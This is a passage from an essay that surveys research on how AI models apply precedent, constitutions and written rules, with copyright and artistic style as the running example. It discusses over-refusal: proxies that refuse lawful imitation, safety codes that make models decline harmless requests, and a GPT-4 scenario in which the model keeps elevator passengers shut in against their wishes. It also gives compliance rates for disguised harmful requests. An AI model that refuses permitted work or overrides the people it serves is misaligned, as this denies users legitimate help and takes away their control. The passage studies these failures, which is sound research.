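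Mullins proves that if courts may always reread a precedent as resting on more of its facts, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. In the pictures, if a later court rereads precedent A as resting on p1 and p2 together, and precedent B as resting on d2 and d3 together, the number of forced outcomes falls from 16 to 8. Mullins considers such rereading a constrained form of overruling, and defends the reason model by arguing for further limits on when courts may do it. A developer who teaches an AI model from judgments must also decide when to allow rereading. If the AI model applies every stated reason at face value, it will follow precedents where some judges would not feel bound, but if it can reread freely, the stated reasons will hardly constrain it.

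Real collections of cases also contain contradictions. Suppose another court overlooked precedent A and found for the copier on {p1, d1} because of d1. The standard reason model doesn't cover this situation because it assumes a consistent case base. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops Horty's suggestion that a court need only avoid adding new inconsistencies. A later court may then decide {p1, d1} either way, because the contradiction already exists. It must still find for the owner on {p1, p2, d1}, because no court has yet ranked d1 above p1 and p2 together. Canavotto proves that under this approach a court always has at least one permitted decision.

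This limits the effect of conflicting precedents without deciding which was right. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) adds the information a lawyer would look for, namely when the cases were decided and how the courts rank. A model that has learned only facts and outcomes can't use either the dates or the court hierarchy.

### A consistency test for any decision-maker

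The same mathematics applies to a model that only outputs verdicts. Such a model is a classifier, a function that takes the features of a case and returns a category, here "owner", "copier" or "either". Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all its precedents and meets one further condition. Adding factors in a side's favour, or removing factors against it, must never change a verdict for that side.

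This suggests a way to test a language model on contested cases without knowing the right answer. A tester can ask for a verdict on {p1, d2}, then on {p1, p3, d2}. If the owner wins the first, weaker case but loses the second, stronger one, the two verdicts cannot both belong to a consistent body of law. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a model that always found for the owner would also pass.

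### How well models follow the steps

Accuracy on outcomes can hide differences in how well models reason. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, always answering "violation" would have been right 77 percent of the time. Models matched that figure or beat it by one case, but ratings of their reasoning differed markedly between test conditions.

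In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested models on these steps directly. They generated pairs of artificial trade-secret cases, each with four CATO factors, and asked models to find the differences that would justify distinguishing the precedent. A program computed the correct answers from formal definitions. The prompts included definitions and an example, so the models needed little knowledge of trade-secret law. The test had three tasks of 253 items each.

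In the easiest task, models had to list every distinction between the precedent and the new case. A distinction is either a factor that helped the side that won the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor that helps the side that lost and appears only in the new case. Differences that make the new case even stronger for the side that won don't count.

Suppose a company lost the precedent case because it had no security measures. In the new case, another company also had none and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but the defendant knew that the information was confidential. The waiver is not a distinction, because it only helps the defendant, and the defendant also won the precedent case. The defendant's knowledge is a distinction because it helps the company.

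The next task was to analyse a single distinction using CATO's hierarchy. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a legal concern that nothing in the other case effectively supports. A lawyer can downplay it if a different factor in the other case effectively supports the same concern. In the example, the defendant's knowledge supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and nothing in the precedent does, so the plaintiff can emphasise the distinction and the defendant can't downplay it.

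To decide whether support is effective, models had to trace paths through the hierarchy. Each link is strong or weak, and one weak link makes the whole path weak. A factor with a strong path gives effective support, but a factor with a weak path does so only if no opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to the same concern. Because a factor can feed into several concerns, a lawyer may be able to emphasise a distinction by citing one concern while an opponent downplays it by citing another.

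In the hardest task, models had to list all the significant distinctions, those that a lawyer can emphasise and an opponent cannot downplay. Five of the six models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | List distinctions | Analyse one distinction | List all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
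| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3 (non-thinking) | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

In the last column, a model earned credit only if its list matched the correct one exactly, so finding three of four significant distinctions scored the same as finding none. Some of the fall is therefore expected, because small errors add up. The thinking version of Qwen3 was right about 79 percent of the time on a single distinction. If an item has four distinctions to analyse and errors are independent, the model should get all four right about 38 percent of the time, which is close to its actual 34 percent.

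The same arithmetic predicts 72 percent for GPT-5, far above its actual 23 percent. Even with eight distinctions, the most two four-factor cases can have, it predicts 52 percent, so something else must have lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues generated separate items for each task, and those in the last task may have been harder. GPT-5 may also have lost track when it had to do the whole analysis at once, or consistently misread one definition, which would make many items wrong under exact scoring.

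The definitions leave some room for misreading. The prompt told models to look for alternative support in the other case. In the appendix's worked example, the distinction is in the new case, and Zhang and colleagues look for alternative support in that same case to decide whether the defendant can downplay it. Both readings give the same answer in this example, but they could differ in others. Partial scores for each distinction would have shown how much of the fall came from misreading the definitions and how much from losing track of the reasoning.

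At least one recorded error was a simple oversight. The correct analysis required noticing that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques, but gpt-oss-120b missed how that factor connected to the relevant legal issue. It concluded that the precedent offered no alternative support and called a distinction significant when an opponent could have downplayed it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models reasoned at greater length before wrong answers. On the single-distinction task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning before wrong answers and 3,081 before right ones. On both of the harder tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong. Difficult items probably lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes.

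The two versions of Qwen3 suggest the opposite. The thinking version far outperformed the non-thinking one on both harder tasks, and although it used the most tokens of any model, it had the best score on the hardest task.

All six models date from 2025, and as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. The scores are best read as a record of where earlier models failed. The program that produced the answer key doesn't make these mistakes, so a developer whose cases are already written as lists of factors could use it instead of a language model. Language models would be more useful for the earlier step of reading a description of a dispute and identifying its factors.

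### Finding factors in text

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's factors in the activations of three small open models. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If a simple classifier can use them to predict whether a passage describes a product that can be reverse-engineered, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

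Real judgments mix many factors, so Zhang and Ashley had one language model write short passages that each expressed a chosen factor. Another model checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with factors and 901 without any. A human check confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

For each of the 26 factors, Zhang and Ashley trained a classifier on about half the passages and tested it on the rest. They measured how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best of the three depths they examined in each model, the classifier for every factor reached at least 0.998.

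They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of thousands of features, few of which are active at once. A classifier averaged about 0.95 with one well-chosen feature, about 0.99 with five, and between 0.53 and 0.58 with five picked at random.

However, a classifier that used only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage, with no language model, also scored close to perfect. A passage about missing security measures tends to contain phrases such as "no access controls", so counting phrases is enough to classify it. The high scores therefore don't show that the models can recognize the legal concept without its usual wording.

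Some of the chosen features may blur distinctions that lawyers care about. In the smallest Qwen model, the best single feature for "competitors could reverse-engineer the product" was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". The difference can matter a great deal, because a defendant who could have worked out the secret honestly may still have stolen it. Using several features or the full activations might separate the two.

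Zhang and Ashley propose a harder test with passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. They also suggest suppressing a feature to see whether the model's answers change. Without such an experiment, nobody knows whether a model uses the information the classifier finds. An equivalent test for the pictures would describe the same pose twice, once as a photographer's invention and once as the stock pose of a genre.

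### Reasoning from cases that nobody has broken into factors

Dividing old judgments into factors takes a great deal of expert work, and a new dispute may depend on a factor that nobody has listed. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, left the past cases as ordinary prose and listed factors only for the new case. A language model read each past case, judged whether the new case's factors covered everything in it and, if so, extracted that past case's factors. A conventional program then worked out the verdict.

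The program starts with a default verdict, which a past case can overturn if all its factors are present in the new one. A more detailed past case with the opposite outcome can overturn that case. For example, suppose a bank once refused a credit card to an applicant with a limited credit history, and later approved one for an applicant with a limited history, a low income and a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval doesn't apply because the new applicant has neither a low income nor a long, stable job, so the program follows the refusal.

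Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared this hybrid with a single prompt containing all the cases, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors. When the new case had six factors, the hybrid's accuracy was only 24 to 46 percent, depending on the model and the default verdict. Its accuracy rose to between 96 and 100 percent when the new case had all ten factors, while the single prompt's accuracy on those cases ranged from zero to 90 percent.

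The hybrid was strongest where the language model's reading task was easiest. A new case with all ten factors covers every past case, so every past case is relevant. With six factors, only about one possible past case in sixteen is relevant, and the models accepted far too many.

With the single prompt, the models sometimes made a different error, counting favourable and unfavourable factors even after being told to ignore which way a factor pointed. A sensible loan officer might also count them, but the experimenters had assigned most past outcomes at random and scored answers by whether they matched the formal procedure. The test therefore measured adherence to an unusual method more than good judgment about credit.

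Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, studied newer models and more natural cases. They wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under the policies of nine real companies and agencies, and kept 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed models each request beside three nearly identical past cases, and varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately.

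In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that did not work but excluded minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. When shown three weaker past claims, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, it approved the refund in none of six attempts if those claims were recorded as denied, and in all six if the same claims were recorded as approved.

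Across all requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Under the result model of precedent, consistency requires a company that approved a weaker claim to approve a stronger one, and DeepSeek approved 77 percent of requests in that condition. A company that denied a stronger claim should also deny a weaker one, and DeepSeek approved only 6 percent of those requests. The other two combinations don't determine the new decision, and DeepSeek's approval rates there were 32 and 40 percent. The result model fits these comparisons only roughly, because many of the past cases differed from the request on several points or fell under another part of the policy.

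In this experiment, though, following the records counted as a fault, because Yao and colleagues had told the models to apply the written criteria. They were testing what happens when recorded decisions are wrong. Warning DeepSeek that records might contain mistakes reduced the effect from 39 points to 22.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the records. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable tendency to follow them, and in one version of the test Sol's decisions shifted away from them. In that same version, Opus's average shift was near zero, but recorded approvals made it more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. Nobody told these models that past decisions were binding, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would follow precedent when they should.

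Yao and colleagues also removed the recorded decisions and left only the facts. A case without a decision binds nobody under either model of precedent. Yet all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the requests appeared beside strong claims than beside weak ones, by between 13 and 41 points. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water. The biggest shifts, about 40 points, were in Opus and Sol, neither of which had shown a pull towards the recorded decisions.

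## Defining the boundary for a model by written rules

Yao and colleagues told their models to apply written policies, but recorded decisions still influenced some of the models. Developers nevertheless rely mainly on written text to specify how a model should behave, partly because anyone can read the text and object to it. A sentence about copyright in such a text changes the stories a model writes only after several stages of training, and during much of that training a model has to interpret the sentence.

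### How a written principle changes a model

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the classic method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a constitution, a written document of principles for training or steering a model, to train an assistant to be less harmful without asking people to label any answer as harmful.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In response to a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invaded the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking.

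Each principle was a pair of instructions like these, one asking for a critique and one for a revision. Many of the 16 principles were similar, and a program picked one at random for each round. After four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model picked the better answer according to a randomly chosen principle, such as favoring the answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. These choices and human judgments about helpfulness trained a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. In comparisons, people preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

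The finished assistant does not need to consult the principles because it has been trained on the results of about 730,000 rewrites and 180,000 comparisons, in each of which a model applied a principle as it understood it. If a developer added a principle against copying protected expression, the model making the comparisons would have to use what it learned in pretraining to decide where protected expression begins.

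Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions generally improved the answers. Such errors matter little for wifi hacking, because almost any disapproving rewrite is better than the original answer. They would matter more for artistic style, where a critique that wrongly labeled lawful imitation as copying would lead to an overly cautious rewrite, which the assistant would then learn from.

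The method can at least record doubt. If the comparing model gave one answer a 60 percent chance of being better, Bai and colleagues trained on that probability, which worked much better than treating every choice as certain. When the model reasoned in writing first, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. That improved the assistant's behaviour but made a clear case look almost as doubtful as a contested one.

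### What developers write now

Anthropic's constitution of 2023 was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Fortune (2026). Its replacement, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), is a long document that explains the company's reasons. Clear rules, according to the document, are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for users to manipulate the model. But they often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose.

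Anthropic mostly chose judgment over written rules. It worries that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A model trained to refuse every imitation of a living artist could learn something similar. Anthropic still absolutely prohibits a few extremely dangerous actions, such as helping to make biological weapons.

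Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. According to TechInformed, the data include conversations where the constitution is relevant and answers that fit its values. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, provided they don't conflict with the constitution. These guidelines could include detailed instructions about imitation.

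OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is organised more like a legal code. Every instruction has a level of authority, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override instructions at the highest level, called root. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts copyright at root level, in a single sentence that requires the assistant to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. In the two examples that follow, the assistant should decline to give the full lyrics of a song still in copyright and decline to bypass a news site's paywall. Neither the sentence nor the examples mention style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and list no change to the copyright section.

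OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company uses worked examples to help people and models apply a principle consistently in grey areas, and that these often involve a hard request near an important boundary. The copyright examples involve easier requests. A post on the blog thezvi objects that everybody agrees reproducing a whole song goes too far, and asks how much description of it would be acceptable.

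The Spec's bomb examples are much more informative. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the assistant should calculate it. If the user says they want to build the bomb and asks how much explosive to buy, the assistant should refuse. The arithmetic is identical, so the pair shows that the stated intention makes the difference. A similar pair for style could contrast a view of Chicago in Saul Steinberg's manner with a poster that reuses the buildings and lettering from his *New Yorker* cover.

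OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs explicit rulings to supplement it. It also lists reasons why models depart from the text. Training may lag behind a revision, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A clearer sentence about style in the Spec would not solve these problems, but it would make failures easier to recognise.

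### Repeating the legal phrase

The simplest written rule for the style line is that the model should not copy protected expression. This is hard to fault as a statement of law, and it has some practical value. Under this rule, the model should disregard considerations such as whether the artist would be annoyed, and draw on whatever it learned about copyright in pretraining.

An instruction not to copy protected expression doesn't locate the boundary between expression and ideas, and Learned Hand thought nobody ever could. A model asked for a play about feuding families would still have to decide how many of the incidents in Anne Nichols's play it could reuse. If the instruction defined its terms, the model would have to interpret those definitions too.

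The phrase also does not specify which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are located, or where the developer or user is based. The choice could change the answer, because a jury in California may still have to judge a work's overall feel, which European courts disregard.

### Substituting something measurable

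A developer can avoid these questions by choosing a proxy, an easily detected feature that tends to accompany infringement. For text, it might forbid any output that matches more than 20 consecutive words of an existing work. For style, it might have the model refuse any request that names a living artist.

OpenAI adopted a proxy of the second kind for images. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it said in the accompanying safety report that the system would refuse to generate images in the style of a living artist. It called this a conservative approach and linked it to artists' concerns. Within days, users were turning family photographs into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI told reporters that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted broader studio styles. Ghibli's best-known director, Hayao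 Miyazaki, was alive at the time. Copyright law does not distinguish between a person's style and a studio's.

Comparing the two proxies with the law on four requests shows where they go wrong.

| Request | Likely position in US copyright law | Limit of 20 matching words | Refusal to imitate living artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new story in a living novelist's style | Lawful | Allows | Refuses |
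| The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | Lawful | Refuses | Allows |
| A detailed retelling of *A Game of Thrones* in fresh words | May infringe | Allows | Allows |
| A poster that reuses the buildings and lettering from Steinberg's cover | Infringes | Allows | Allows |

Jane Austen's sentence has 23 words and has been free to copy for generations. Judge Stein's ruling on ChatGPT's summary suggests that the retelling may infringe. Steinberg died in 1999, so he is not a living artist, but the copyright in his 1976 cover will last for decades more.

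Using both proxies together or lowering the word limit would not help with the last two requests, because those requests take plot, characters and drawings.

A proxy can still be a reasonable choice. Long verbatim copying is a risk for developers, and a program can detect it easily and consistently. A company may also want its model to refuse some lawful requests so that it stays on good terms with artists. But a model's success at avoiding matching words or famous names is not evidence that it has learned the legal standard.

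### Five model judges and 56 principles

Vague wording would be less of a problem if all models understood it the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The study turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into a requirement, for example that a response must "support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The paper calls these requirements rules, but most are standards, because somebody still has to decide what brotherhood requires of a particular answer.

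The study used 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and chatbots. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as model judges, meaning models that decide a case or grade a text against a norm. Each judge saw the prompt, the chatbot's response and one principle, and had to say yes or no on whether the response complied. The judges applied all 56 principles to 1,000 of the conversations, and applied the five that caused the most disagreement to all 5,000.

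For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed more than 85 percent of the time on two principles, one requiring responses to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

A single dissent among five judges is enough to break unanimity. If each judge independently departed from a shared answer just 13 percent of the time, the panel would split in about half of all conversations. The 85 percent figures are harder to explain by occasional dissent. Five judges tossing coins would split about 94 percent of the time, so on those two principles the panel wasn't far from chance.

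*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference version of the study, treats disagreement between judges as a sign that a principle is ambiguous. Some of the disagreement may arise because the principle is irrelevant to the response. The original principles asked a model to choose the better of two answers, and if neither had anything to do with equality, the choice mattered little. The rewritten principle requires a response to clearly recognise a right to equality. A soup recipe doesn't do this, but the judges had no option to answer that the principle did not apply, so one might fail the recipe for not mentioning equality while another might pass it because it did no harm.

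Another result supports this explanation. He and colleagues gave one of the judges, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different instructions for reading each principle. Its verdicts on the equality principle hardly changed and were, by their measure, the most stable of the 56, yet this principle was among those the panel disagreed on most. Each model may have interpreted the principle consistently, but differently from the other models. A developer who tested the wording on only one model would have thought it was clear.

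Models also tended to read principles broadly. He and colleagues compared the verdicts the judges gave by default with those they gave when told to read a principle narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings conflicted, all five judges leaned towards the broad one on average, although most of them read a few principles narrowly, including one about not offending non-Western cultures. If models also read a principle about respecting creators broadly, they would tend to refuse lawful imitation, since a person could easily take its purpose to include protecting an artist's distinctive style. He and colleagues did not test such a principle.

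An older exchange with GPT-4 shows how broadly a model can read a rule. He and colleagues gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and put it in charge of an elevator during a deadly epidemic. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them from infection and was still keeping them inside after sixteen imagined hours, even though one passenger was crying.

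### Telling the judges how to read

Courts face the same difficulty with statutes, and lawyers have developed conventions for reading them. He et al. adapted twelve of these conventions into instructions for model judges. Two were the narrow and broad readings, and the other ten were more specific strategies, mostly based on presumptions that human judges use, such as giving words their ordinary meaning. The instructions were meant to make the model judges approach the principle in the same way without changing the principle itself.

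On the five most divisive principles, the panel of judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when it had no instruction on how to read the principle. But no single instruction worked best for every principle. He et al. scored each instruction by how much it reduced disagreement in conversations where the judges had been divided, minus the disagreement it created where they had been unanimous. Most instructions produced a net reduction in disagreement on a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about the user. On the principle about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve did, and the rest created more disagreement than they removed.

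An instruction can also lead judges to agree on the wrong answer. A developer who told every judge to read "respect creators" broadly might get consistent verdicts in favor of refusing far too much. Choosing between a narrow and a broad reading settles part of what the principle means, so the developer is still making the decision that the original wording left open.

### Rewriting the principle

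The other remedy from He and colleagues was to reword the rules until different readings led to the same verdict. They kept Qwen2.5-32B as the judge and treated its verdicts under the twelve reading strategies as the opinions of twelve interpreters. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one dissents, and 1 when they split evenly.

A smaller model proposed new wordings in two ways. In the first, it was given three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed and suggested ten revisions, and a program kept the one that produced the least disagreement. This was repeated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became negligible. In the second, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to write better revisions. Four fifths of its reward depended on agreement between the interpreters and one fifth on how close the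 revision stayed to the original text.

He and colleagues applied both methods to the five principles on which the twelve interpreters had disagreed most. They then selected revisions that most of the seven human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning. The averages below are for the 5,000 conversations, none of which had been used to write the revisions.

| Original principle, shortened | Revision, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
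|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
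| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain. That probably explains much of the improvement, because a soup recipe plainly does not promote torture, but whether it opposes torture is debatable. However, the new wording might allow content that the old wording ruled out, such as a cheerful, neutral description of a slave market.

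The last two revisions look about as vague as the originals, so it is less clear why disagreement almost vanished. The wording may suit Qwen2.5-32B in particular, since that model judged the revisions both while the smaller model was writing them and in the final test. He and colleagues did not report results for the new versions on the panel of five different models, where the equality principle had caused trouble.

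The human reviewers rejected the first method's revisions because they changed the meaning. One revision replaced the instruction to minimise long-term risks for humanity with a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The program optimised for agreement between interpreters, and they can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, even though that has almost nothing to do with the original principle.

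The same pressure would apply to a principle about artists. "Respect creators' rights" leaves more room for argument than "never match more than 20 consecutive words", so a search for agreement would favour the word limit. The reinforcement-learning method guards against this by rewarding wording close to the original, but a small change in wording can still greatly change the meaning, as when "oppose" becomes "do not promote". He et al. acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended, and they recommend human review of the final text.

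### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Even a good rule about style would take a great deal of work to write. In Kaplow's economic analysis, the more often a norm applies, the stronger the case for doing that work. A rule takes more work to create than a standard because lawmakers have to investigate and settle its content in advance, but they only do this once. Using a standard takes more work every time, because judges have to settle its content in each case and people have to guess beforehand what a judge will decide.

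In symbols, let F be the cost of creating a norm, c the cost each time somebody applies it, and n the number of applications. A rule is cheaper overall when

n × (c_standard − c_rule) > F_rule − F_standard.

Suppose a developer could write a detailed rule on imitation for $300,000, or a one-sentence standard for $10,000. Applying the rule costs 0.1 cents per request, while applying the standard costs 1 cent because the model reasons for longer. The rule saves 0.9 cents per request, so it recovers its extra $290,000 after about 32 million requests. A court might never hear that many copyright disputes, but a popular chatbot could receive that many requests for creative work. On these invented figures, Kaplow's argument favours the rule for the chatbot and the standard for the court.

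Mistakes can outweigh these savings. If the rule wrongly refuses one more request in every hundred than the standard does, and each wrong refusal costs a user $1, the rule's errors add 1 cent per request, which is more than the 0.9 cents it saves. Each request then adds to the rule's cost instead of helping to recover it. Frequent use favors a rule only if the rule is accurate enough, and neither of the proxies for style appears to be.

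Kaplow would object to blaming these mistakes on rules as such. A crude rule makes more errors than a careful judge, but a sufficiently detailed rule could reproduce the judge's decisions. A copyright rule that detailed would have to cover plots, drawings, photographs and computer programs, including works that nobody has created yet. It would take far more work to write, and it would still contain general words such as "recognisable".

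Whether a written provision is worth its cost also depends on how often similar situations arise. A model can apply its copyright norm a billion times and still meet many situations too rare to justify a provision. Suppose that each type of request needs its own provision, and working one out costs $900. At a saving of 0.9 cents per request, the provision pays for itself after 100,000 requests of that type. Requests for a bedtime story in the manner of a famous children's author might reach that number, but requests to turn a photograph of a trumpeter into a woodcut for a beer label almost certainly would not.

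Language models also weaken one of the assumptions behind the argument. Judges and lawyers are expensive, so a legal standard costs much more to apply than a speed limit. For a model, applying a standard may take only a few more seconds of computing than applying a rule. As that gap shrinks, a rule must be applied more times before it saves more work than it took to write. But standards are still less predictable than rules. An illustrator who wants to know whether a chatbot will imitate her drawings, or a user planning a comic book that depends on it doing so, can predict its behavior better from a rule than from an instruction to respect creators.

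Kaplow pointed out that precedent can give a standard some of the advantages of a rule. The first court to face a type of dispute has to work out how to settle it, and later courts can reuse the answer. A developer could do the same by waiting until a type of request arises, deciding it carefully, and reusing the decision for later requests of that type.

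## Defining the boundary for a model by decided cases

A developer that has some careful decisions to reuse can pass them on to a model in three ways. It can fine-tune the model on them. It can store them and have a program add the few that most resemble each new request to the prompt. Or it can build a repository before any request arrives, by collecting and inventing many cases and asking people to judge them, and use it later for training or retrieval.

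### Training on decided cases

For fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with the answers the model should give, often with written reasoning between them. For example, the developer would pair a request for a view of Chicago in Saul Steinberg's style with a helpful answer, and a request to reuse the buildings and lettering he drew with a refusal and a reason. The trained model should then give similar answers without any cases in its prompt.

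In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared training on cases with training on written rules, for safety rather than law. They started from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about a detailed written specification before answering, and suspected that long codes make models rigid. For example, a model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help an instructor create an exercise in which students attack a simple website they host themselves.

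They first changed only the prompt. One version contained a detailed safety code, and the other a short instruction to respect social norms and the law, with some illustrative cases. All three open models complied with fewer harmful requests with the cases than with the code. But the smaller Llama model sometimes did best with neither. When the experimenters disguised the harmful requests in one common way, it complied with 44 percent of them without any safety prompt, 72 percent with the cases and 78 percent with the code.

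The code also made every model less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that it drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

They then trained two small models on about 500 harmful requests, using a different kind of answer for each model. The table shows how many disguised harmful requests each model complied with afterwards.

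| Training | Llama 3 8B | Deepthought 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% |
| Flat refusals | 37% | 51% |
| Reasoning from the detailed code | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning from the short instruction and cases | 30% | 79% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 20% | 76% |

Flat refusals protected Deepthought best, but they also made both models refuse many harmless requests. Cases worked better than the code on both models, though only slightly on Deepthought.

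It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the cases, because the prompts with cases also contained a rule much shorter than the code. Jin and colleagues did not test the short rule alone or the long code with cases added, so the models may have performed better because they had less text to process.

The model was supposed to refuse every request in the training set. During reinforcement learning, it lost a point for complying, got nothing for refusing without reasons and gained a point for refusing with reasons. It still answered slightly more harmless requests after training than before (89 percent, up from 88, for Llama). Jin and colleagues partly credit a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. A training set this one-sided would be risky for teaching the style line. If the copyright owner won every dispute in the data, a model could fit all the cases by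 always siding with the owner.

Nobody can tell from a fine-tuned model's answer which decisions produced it, and a developer also cannot delete one overruled precedent from billions of parameters. Caputo proposes training a classifier on case law to check whether a judge's decision continues the pattern of past ones, and acknowledges that the classifier would have to keep up with changes in the law, as when the Supreme Court replaced the "clear and present danger" test for restricting speech with a narrower one about imminent lawless action.

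### Retrieving similar cases

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, and the developer supplies a store of past cases with their outcomes and a way to measure how similar two cases are. Anyone can trace a decision to particular cases, and the developer can remove an overruled case from the store in seconds.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a version in which past decisions are binding. They had first circulated the method in 2023. A program retrieves the 15 past cases nearest to the new one, measuring nearness with embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, and they tend to be close together when the texts have similar meanings. A person or a language model then marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable. The program adopts the most common decision among the precedents, using the nearest precedent to break a tie. If no case was marked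 as a precedent, the program adopts the decision in the nearest retrieved case.

One comment in the study invited readers of a gaming forum to join a chat group for a Roblox game. Suppose a participant marked five earlier comments as precedents, and moderators had removed four of them. The program would remove the invitation too, whatever the participant thought of it.

The study tested content moderation and toxicity rating, not legal reasoning. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether comments should stay up. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the moderators' actual decision. They also recruited 60 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. These participants had all seen toxic posts online, and one group had also been the target of them. For this task, the correct answer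 was the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience, rounded to a whole number.

For comparison, other participants worked from written rules, either the community's published guidelines or a list adapted from the original instructions for rating toxicity. GPT-4-turbo did the same tasks with cases and with rules. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

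| Group | People | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
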